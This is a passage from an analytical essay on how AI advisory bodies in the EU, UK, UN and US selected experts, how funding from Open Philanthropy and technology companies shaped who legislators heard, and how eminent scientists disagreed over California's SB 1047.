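The group also argued about long-term risk. An earlier draft had a section, partly written by Metzinger, on the danger that AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently or develop consciousness. He thought this was very unlikely but should not be ignored. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the section was removed. The group reduced it to a footnote, writing that some members thought such systems could be a long-term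 risk while "many others consider this unrealistic".

Smuha confirms that members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the two sides often did not match the stakeholder groups. Anyone who sorted the members by employer might have predicted the fight over red lines, but not this dispute. Floridi is a less clear case because Google and Microsoft funded his Oxford laboratory, though he said funders had no influence on his work.

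The footnote was the EU's official record of what its chosen experts thought in 2019 about superintelligence, but it is not much use to a legislator. "Some" and "many" could mean 20 and 32 members or 5 and 47. The footnote gives no names or probability, and because it gives no timeframe, nobody can later check whether "unrealistic" was correct.

### Direct appointment in London

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. This was a team of researchers inside government who would test the most capable AI models. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

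Eleven weeks after he started, Hogarth published the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which named seven members of an advisory board and gave a short description of each:

- Yoshua Bengio was the winner of a Turing Award, "the Nobel Prize of Computing", and a professor in Montreal.
- Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, was a leading researcher on alignment and had run a team at OpenAI.
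- Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, had spent 18 years in the civil service.
- Alex van Someren was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
- Matt Clifford was one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the coming AI summit.

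These descriptions list prizes, posts and years of service. When Hogarth credited Keast-Butler with an "impressive track record", he was referring to her career countering terrorists, cyber-criminals and hostile states, not to accurate predictions.

Hogarth gave a good reason for putting security officials beside AI researchers. An AI that writes software well might help hackers, and one that models biology well might help somebody make a weapon. A professor of machine learning may know whether a model can do these things, while GCHQ officials know more about who would try and how well Britain could stop them. Assessing these risks requires expertise from each field. But the two AI researchers on the board were already worried about catastrophic risk, and none of the seven members was a known sceptic of such risk.

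Hogarth measured his progress in hiring by adding up his researchers' years of experience. When he arrived, the department had one specialist in frontier AI, with three years' experience. The team's total passed 50 years by September and reached 150 by the end of October, according to his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). This measure doesn't distinguish fifteen people with ten years each from fifty with three, or show whether they had good judgment. The researchers came from companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and from safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction that May and was also a Taskforce partner. Other partners, including a cybersecurity firm and a non-profit that studied AI's effects on society, had different interests.

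Direct appointment made sense for the Taskforce's main job. Hogarth wanted the government to test models itself so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", and he needed people who knew how to run the tests. A committee with seats for every interest could not have done the testing in the eight weeks left before the summit. Direct appointment is harder to defend for the board, whose members advised on which risks mattered.

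### Who went to Bletchley

The British government chose the guests for the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They included ministers from the United States and China, the heads of leading AI companies, researchers and some non-profits. Just before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent the Prime Minister an open letter. They objected that the summit was closed, that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it concentrated on remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules.

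The critics had a stronger case against the agenda than against the guest list. Any two-day meeting has to leave most people out, and a summit on the most advanced models needed the companies that made them. But by inviting people to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, the government had already decided which dangers came first, and guests who would have put wrongful arrests or job losses at the top had little chance to change that.

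The guest list for the 2023 Bletchley summit also helped determine who could nominate experts afterwards. Governments at the summit backed an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, with advice from a panel of nominees. According to the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the 30 nations that Britain had invited to the summit could nominate members, as could the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The UN has 193 member states, so more than 160 countries had no nominee of their own.

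### A chair with the last word

Under the written rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Yoshua Bengio, alone makes the final decision on the content of the International AI Safety Report, though people often describe its writers as having full discretion. Bengio chose the writers and their senior advisers, set the scope and had authority over the final wording. The rules also required the report to stay neutral on policy, disclose its contributors' interests, and acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

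The advisory panel had a set procedure for handling disagreements. It met at least twice to comment on drafts, and the chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus. If they failed, the chair decided. Members then saw a nearly final version, and anyone who still objected could have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix.

This procedure makes a threat to walk out less powerful than it was in Brussels, because the chair can print the objection and continue. Readers, including legislators, can also see who disagreed and in which direction. In the interim report of May 2024, for example, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

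But only panel members could add a footnote, and most of them were not independent scientists. More than half of those on the July 2025 list worked for governments, public agencies or international bodies. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. A machine-learning researcher who thought fears of extinction were baseless could not add a footnote unless a government had nominated them. Otherwise, they had to rely on Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, to describe their view fairly.

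Judging by the interim report, he did this reasonably well. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, called it "sober yet prudent" and thought it acknowledged the main uncertainties and debates. They were not entirely detached, since the paper's two dozen authors include Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who wrote sympathetically about activism by the AI community. But the only dissent they mention, Ireland's, was about tone rather than any particular finding. They were more critical of the process, complaining that Britain had set the rules unilaterally, left out most of the world and considered only risks, when many countries cared as much or more about AI's benefits.

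According to the publication page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), however, the chair and the panel agreed the rules. Both accounts can be true if the panel accepted a text that officials in London had written.

### Forty people from 2,600 applicants

The UN began in 2023 with a temporary advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General. In 2024 it proposed a permanent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. That autumn the UN invited anyone in the world to apply. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 unpaid places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 succeeded, compared with about one in ten for the EU's group.

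The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* set out three criteria: outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. The Secretary-General would also consider nominations from governments and look for candidates from developing countries. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not apply.

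The cap on nationality reduces the panel's expertise. If, say, half of the forty best-qualified candidates were American, the UN could take only two of those twenty. But the cap applies to citizenship, so an Indian or French citizen at a laboratory in California would not count as American. The cap on affiliation is easier to defend, since a third colleague from one institute would probably add little independent judgment.

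The General Assembly appointed all 40 candidates on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the United States forced the vote and that it and Paraguay voted against the list. The American representative objected to the UN having such a panel at all, calling it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and wanted the UN to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The representative did not name any member as unqualified.

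Ukraine abstained and expressed serious reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict. The Assembly had to accept or reject the list as a whole, so a country with doubts about one name could only vote against everybody or abstain.

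Britain voted for the UN panel but urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided. The UN had therefore chosen its experts before there was an agreed way to handle disagreements among them, whereas Bengio's report had a written procedure for this before its first edition came out.

### Nobody asked for a forecasting record

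None of the published criteria included the accuracy of an applicant's past predictions about AI. The EU wanted competence and experience. Under the rules for the International AI Safety Report, the chair is to choose writers from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". Britain published no criteria for the Taskforce's board, and its descriptions of the members mention no forecasts. The UN came closest by including "foresight and scenario-building" in its long list of relevant fields, but a candidate could qualify in that field by having written scenarios, regardless of their accuracy.

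The omission is odd, because all these bodies had to think about the future. The EU wanted advice on "mid to long-term" challenges, and the UN describes its panel as an early-warning system that will help separate hype from reality.

There are some good reasons not to require a forecasting record, though. In 2018 very few AI researchers had made enough dated forecasts for anyone to score, so a strict requirement would have excluded nearly all of them. Much of the panels' work is also summarising research, where being able to tell a good paper from a bad one matters more than forecasting well. And the Commission could not have used a member's record on AI capabilities to work out whether Metzinger or Floridi was right about superintelligence.

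Still, the UN could have asked each new member for probabilities on about twenty questions about what AI would be able to do by the end of their three-year term. This would have taken an afternoon and excluded nobody, and the General Assembly would have had at least a rough record of their forecasts to consult before making its next appointments in 2029.

### Is a broader panel slower?

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be both broad enough for governments to accept and quick enough to keep up with AI. Their main example of a broad body was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which gives the findings unusual authority. But a full cycle takes five to seven years, and a five-year-old report on AI would describe systems that hardly anybody still used. Some critics also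 accuse the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of agreement.

Choosing members openly did not take long. The Commission took 14 weeks from its call for applications to its appointments, and the UN took 20, while Hogarth announced his board after 11. The UN was slow because governments first spent years deciding to have a panel. The EU's group published draft guidelines six months after it was appointed, and the interim International AI Safety Report took about as long after Bletchley. Most of the IPCC's delay comes from having governments approve the text, which is a separate decision from who writes it.

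Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended a slow, wide-ranging report by the UN and its member states, and a quick annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists outside the UN. They warned the UN against running its own purely scientific process, which might weaken the message about risk without gaining the support that comes from involving governments. The UN did roughly what they advised against, setting up a panel that reports every year and whose findings governments have no power to review or approve.

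In March 2026 the UN panel elected Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, alongside the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. He had already advised the Taskforce and chaired the International AI Safety Report, so the two reports give legislators less of a second opinion than they would if different people were responsible for them. The vote of 40 people from every region shows respect for him, and many of them may have studied his work closely. But it is weaker evidence in his favour than a choice made without knowledge of the earlier ones, because anyone looking for a chair in 2026 would have thought first of the man who already chaired the other report.

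## How did money and institutional ties affect who was heard?

Keeping a specialist in Washington costs money, and legislators mostly hear from specialists whom somebody pays to be there. In AI, much of the money came from technology companies and from a few philanthropists who feared a catastrophe. Complaints about this funding tend to conflate three different issues.

Money can buy access, so that a funded expert gets a meeting or a desk in a senator's office and an equally good unfunded one does not. Proving this would require comparing the two groups, for instance people who narrowly won a fellowship and people who narrowly missed one. Money can also change what an expert says. Evidence for this would come from comparing the expert's statements before and after the payment with those of similar unpaid people. Or funders can choose people who already agree with them, which their statements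 from before the grant would show.

Funding experts who already share a donor's view can mislead a legislator even if everyone is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 specialists fear extinction from AI, and that one in ten specialists of either opinion takes a job in policy. A senator who meets them all hears two worried specialists and eight calm ones. If a donor pays for eight more worried specialists to join them, the senator hears ten worried and eight calm. The senator may well conclude that the field has become more worried, even though no specialist has changed their mind.

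### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of a fellowship Open Philanthropy had started with nearly $3 million in 2022. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who hosted the Senate's AI forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

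Deborah Raji, who had been a guest at the first forum, told Bordelon that the fellows' backers would draw Congress's attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had ties to the fellows' funder, Open Philanthropy. In Anthropic's case, Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the company, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky was by then married to its president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

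Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that fellows and host offices choose each other, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said the organization had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone else. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

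The answer about screening is not quite complete, because in an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Even without screening, the applicants to a fellowship with this funder would probably include more people worried about those risks than a random sample of engineers would.

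Bordelon showed that the fellows had access, and photographs from the first forum show at least two of them in the room. He did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Heinrich's office said its fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. These accounts don't settle the matter, because senators' offices have reasons to play down an outsider's influence. But the roadmap that Heinrich, Rounds and Young published with Schumer seven months later contained no binding rules, so if the fellows were in the Senate to win strict laws to prevent human extinction, they had little success.

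By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article focused mainly on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI, which suggests that the programme did not dictate their views.

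The evidence of influence is better at RAND, a large think tank to which Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million in April and May 2023. That October its head, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming White House order on AI. Matheny had reason to talk up his staff's influence when addressing them, but he named specific policies. One of his researchers, Jeff Alstott, had testified to a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

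Alstott had sent out a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April, the month of the first grant, and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. The grant therefore probably did not give him the idea. The funder seems to have supported somebody who already agreed with it and helped to keep him where senators would hear him. RAND denied that any funder could influence its conclusions. That may be true, but funders can still affect which researchers a think tank can afford to employ.

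### What 17 interviews found about industry

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spent heavily, with a combined total of nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. That total covers every subject, from taxes to privacy. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million in two grants to one think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and security. Who spent more depends on whether grants to think tanks count as lobbying, and the official lobbying figures leave out whatever the companies gave to universities.

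Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, studied how companies use their influence. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy specialists, mostly American, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the people they approached worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They focused on regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes lobbying for good laws and failed lobbying for bad ones.

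The researchers sorted industry influence into 15 mechanisms. Companies can lobby, obstruct procedures, give money, make threats or hire officials. They can also set the agenda, withhold information or overwhelm officials with it. Officials may side with companies because of a shared identity, personal friendships or their leaders' status. Companies can also work through academics, private auditors and standards bodies, advertising, or the news media.

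Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, or persuading them that any regulation would let China win. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying and private dinners in 13, influence through academics in ten, and control of information in nine. Seven interviewees worried about status, and one said politicians like to be near "the cool tech CEO". Only four thought donations and gifts were already important, and nobody mentioned threats.

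These numbers reflect what well-informed outsiders believed, not what companies did. The sample was small and not random. The researchers showed interviewees an early version of their table of mechanisms before asking which mattered, and they defined agenda-setting so broadly that almost any conversation with an official could count. Still, the interviewees had watched the process closely, and they worried much more about who framed the questions than about who paid for campaigns. Most did not think that American AI policy had been captured.

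One interviewee said that companies can back academics who already sincerely agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". Critics accuse Open Philanthropy of the same practice. Wei and colleagues looked only at corporate influence, though they acknowledge that other interest groups have some. The study came out of RAND, with money from RAND's donors. There is no sign that this affected the interviews, but the study does not cover Horizon.

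Some of the examples also have innocent explanations. An interviewee recalled that Schumer's top aide had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first forum. But it was OpenAI's main partner and one of the world's largest companies, so Schumer would surely have invited it anyway. The hire may have helped Microsoft get a second seat, or it may have made no difference.

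### Thirteen chief executives and one disputed appointment

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. Intelligence Community News' *DHS stands up AI safety and security board* lists 22 members, 13 of whom (59%) ran companies. That is well above industry's share of attendees at Schumer's forums or of people quoted in British and German AI news. Ten of the 13 ran technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The other three ran an airline, an oil company and an arms manufacturer.

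The Department of Homeland Security had reason to include companies on its AI safety board, because private firms own much of the infrastructure and would have to carry out the advice. That reason applies more to the head of Delta Air Lines than to the head of Adobe. In The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, Delta's chief executive talked about using AI to manage crews and turbulence, while the civil rights leader Maya Wiley warned of bias and hate speech. Both probably believed what they said, but making such points was also part of their jobs. Because the department chose 13 chief executives and only a handful of civil rights and civil liberties advocates, it would hear the executives' message more often.

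Ten days before the board's launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. In March the technology site VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources, one of whom also alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. It did not name the staff who had threatened to resign or say how many there were.

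Christiano had helped to develop the method of training language models on human feedback, and had founded a non-profit that tested whether models could escape human control. Few people were better qualified to run such tests. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, had shared a house with Karnofsky, and in 2023 had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He was working on AI safety before Open Philanthropy made its first large grants in the field, so the charge that money bought his opinion is weak. The stronger objection is that the government put someone with strong views in charge of an office that should be neutral. But his job was mainly to measure what models could do, and other laboratories can repeat those measurements. His opinions would matter more in choosing which dangers the institute should look for, which is also part of a head of safety's job.

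Christiano's critics wanted a different kind of technologist, but others thought there were already too many technologists. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) counted only four people with non-technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Every member of an earlier commission on AI and national security had been a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist at the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that understanding how a model works does not mean understanding labour markets, copyright or schools.

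His best example is a task force that Congress set up to study a public computing service for AI researchers. The law required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, but the question, whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of the market, was one for economists. Only two paragraphs of their 104-page report discussed whether this problem existed. Mittelsteadt thought it mostly didn't, but Wei and colleagues cite research to the contrary, that academics depend on companies because universities can't afford the computers. An economist on the task force would probably have noticed that this question needed an answer, though they might not have been able to answer it.

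Mittelsteadt's argument also applies to extinction risk, since much of the case for it depends on how governments and companies would behave. His argument doesn't imply that every non-technical expert is suitable. Homeland Security's board was more varied than the bodies he criticised, but much of the variety came from adding chief executives from other industries.

### Interested alarm and interested denial

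Critics accuse AI companies of promoting distant dangers so that governments will write rules that suit them. They also accuse companies and their investors of denying danger so that governments won't write any rules.

Critics who agree on little else have accused people who warn about AI risk of acting out of self-interest. Andrew Ng made this accusation at the Senate's doomsday forum on behalf of small companies and open-source developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this could work: frightened lawmakers who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, and those people work for the dominant companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of existential risk in 2023 distracted from present harms and brought governments closer to the companies, which helped set the tests for their own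 models.

Stuart Russell said that nearly all the senators' guests who put the risk at zero had money in AI, in effect accusing them of denying the risk out of self-interest. Such denial is harder to spot when the interests are undisclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. A call to wait for more evidence can be reasonable, but readers would want to know which of the people making it stood to gain from waiting. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they regard as capture and found that one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

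Companies' lobbying gives some evidence about which accusation is nearer the truth. If companies had raised the alarm to get rules that kept out competitors, they should have kept supporting such rules once legislators drafted them, but mostly they did not. The AI Now Institute points out that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision within 15 months. By September 2025, according to *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), every leading American AI company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and all but Anthropic wanted federal law to override state laws even if no adequate federal rules replaced them.

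Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed also expected industry to push for weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said AI developers did not yet have profitable products to protect. The other said that if a company needs a billion dollars to train a model, small rivals are already no threat to it. Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of regulatory capture in ways that seem to serve their own interests. An investor who says OpenAI is promoting licensing to hold back competitors may be right, but may also have a financial interest in persuading Congress of it.

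The record of lobbying is much easier to explain if companies wanted to avoid regulation than if they wanted to be regulated. That doesn't prove that the executives who signed the extinction statement were sincere. Apart from any effect on licences, alarm can help a company attract investors, who may assume that a product dangerous enough to end the world is also powerful enough to be valuable. A sincere executive might also oppose a particular bill because they thought it was badly written.

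### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused philanthropists, too, of raising alarm out of self-interest. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post in which he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. As evidence that the campaign had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

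Open Philanthropy answered that it believed technology had greatly improved people's lives, that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It described its motives but did not address the claim about public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more directly that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which were not the issues the billionaires talked about.

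Sacks's evidence is poor because China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth as well as in what Moskovitz has funded. To show that donations changed opinion, he would have needed polls from before and after the spending, or a comparison with otherwise similar countries where donors spent little. Weiss-Blatt's map is good evidence that many organisations depend on few donors, so their agreement counts for less than their number suggests. The map does not show that the donors are wrong or that the public listened to them.

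Adelstein's reply is also out of date. By September 2026, several Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. That month, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Much of the public now shared the donors' concern. But Altman and Amodei had also issued loud warnings that month, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the donors.

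### Which way should a listener correct?

The same employer can benefit from making AI risk seem larger or smaller, so a listener who wants to correct for an expert's bias has to guess which interest is stronger. The correction is easier when a tobacco company's scientist calls smoking safe, because the listener has reason to suspect that the scientist is understating the danger.

A company head's warning about AI can deserve less trust than a neutral expert's or more, depending on whether the company gains or loses from alarm, which a senator can't observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the senator starts at even odds that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. A warning from a disinterested expert who is right 80% of the time would move the senator to 80%. If the company gains from alarm, its head might give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time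 if it were not. That multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the senator should move only to 60%. If the company loses from alarm, its head might give the warning only 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. That multiplies the odds by 8, so the senator should move to about 89%.

In this example, a witness who would give the warning whatever the facts leaves the senator's estimate unchanged at 50%, so suspicion never justifies believing the opposite. Sacks treated the donors' money as a reason to think the danger was exaggerated, and some of his opponents treat venture capital as a reason to think it is real. Either interest is at most a reason to ignore the speaker and look for someone else. Ties also don't reliably predict opinions. At an AI ethics conference, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a circle of strong critics of corporate influence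 how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

Knowing an expert's interests helps more in judging policy advice than in judging claims about risk, because a legislator can work out who a rule would burden without knowing whether AI is dangerous. But knowing the expert's employer is not enough. In 2023 OpenAI's Altman asked Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Both companies had taken money from Moskovitz or his foundation, and both stood to gain if licences kept rivals out. A senator would have learned more by asking each man to name a binding rule his company would accept even if it delayed a product, then checking what the company's lobbyists did when someone wrote the bill.

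## What did California do when leading scientists disagreed?

In late August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom had a month to sign or veto it. Some of the most honoured scientists in the field disagreed about which he should do.

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, test for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any model still in their control. Developers would not have needed a licence and would have assessed their own risks, but one that took poor precautions could have been liable for a catastrophe.

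*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called this the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The press calls Hinton a godfather of AI, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard. The opponents included Andrew Ng; Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the godmother of AI.

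The companies also disagreed. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. The same day, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The bill's sponsors later reported Anthropic's view as "good on balance" and omitted its uncertainty.

A politician could cite an eminent scientist in support of either vote. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, sided with Li and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

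### Arguments about the danger

The four professors warned that people might use AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. They admitted that the timing was uncertain but called the risks probable, speaking "as some of the experts who understand these systems most". This open appeal to their credentials was fair on the question of what neural networks would soon be able to do.

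LeCun, who had won the same award, opposed the bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, and Hinton endorsed their letter. VentureBeat quotes LeCun's reply that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of AI's near future because they were inexperienced, naive about how hard the next steps would be, and too impressed by their employers' lead. Inexperience can hardly explain Hinton's opinion, which leaves LeCun's claim that AI capabilities would progress more slowly than the supporters thought.

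Two Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, disagreed with a third, LeCun, and how far a novice should side with the majority depends partly on how independently the three formed their opinions. If each were right 80% of the time and judged independently, a novice who started at even odds would end up 80% confident that Hinton and Bengio were right, because LeCun's opinion would cancel one of theirs. If Hinton and Bengio were relying on exactly the same evidence and reasoning, their opinions would count as one and the novice would stay at 50%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and even that assumes that Turing Award winners are right about catastrophes 80% of the time, which nobody has shown.

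Most of the other opponents did not base their opposition on the danger being small. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, called the issues behind the bill "very real", though the harms she then named were bias and deepfakes. OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted Congress to regulate them. Ng was closer to LeCun and dismissed the bill's premises as science fiction.

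### Arguments about the law

Most of the dispute was about what the bill would do, and a Turing Award is not evidence about that. Li predicted that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, answered that the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers still controlled, an exception written for open-source developers. A legislative aide could have checked this in the bill's text. Li also worried that the bill would harm university research, but conceded that academic models were then too small for it to cover.

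The aide would also have needed to check dates. Ng attacked the bill in early summer and Li on 6 August, but legislators amended it in the middle of that month, so by September Li's article was about an earlier version. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, said the new version was about halfway between the original and what it wanted, and that the amendments had greatly reduced its worries about innovation.

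OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The professors thought this was absurd because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. Both sides were predicting how firms would behave, so an economist would have been a better witness than any of the computer scientists.

Ng (2024) made a more general objection in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, comparing an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, we would lose the blenders as well, so governments should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology. He pointed out that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to do harm. Bengio wanted precautions before release, because people were using one open model on a massive scale to generate child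 pornography and its developer could not take it back. The two men largely agreed about the technology but disagreed on the political question of who should be held responsible for misuse.

In the letter he signed for Anthropic, Dario Amodei attributed much of the experts' disagreement to the speed of progress. Fast progress makes rules urgent, but it also means researchers are still working out the best safety methods, so legislators don't know what to require. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to legislate yet.

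### Arguments about motives

After the veto, Ng's *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) repeated the accusation he had made at the Senate's doomsday forum, that some people spread fear of AI for their own ends. The professors wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company can reasonably object to paying for audits to guard against something it thinks will never happen.

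LeCun's employer was widely known, but Fortune did not disclose Li's interest to readers of her article. TIME reported that her $1 billion start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. In a note under her article, Fortune described her only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". Under Bengio's reply, it disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the piece.

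The support from company employees is more informative, since some of them worked for firms that opposed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI among the signatories, though his signature is less informative because Musk also backed the bill. Publicly disagreeing with an employer is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong about AI.

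### The veto and the new advisers

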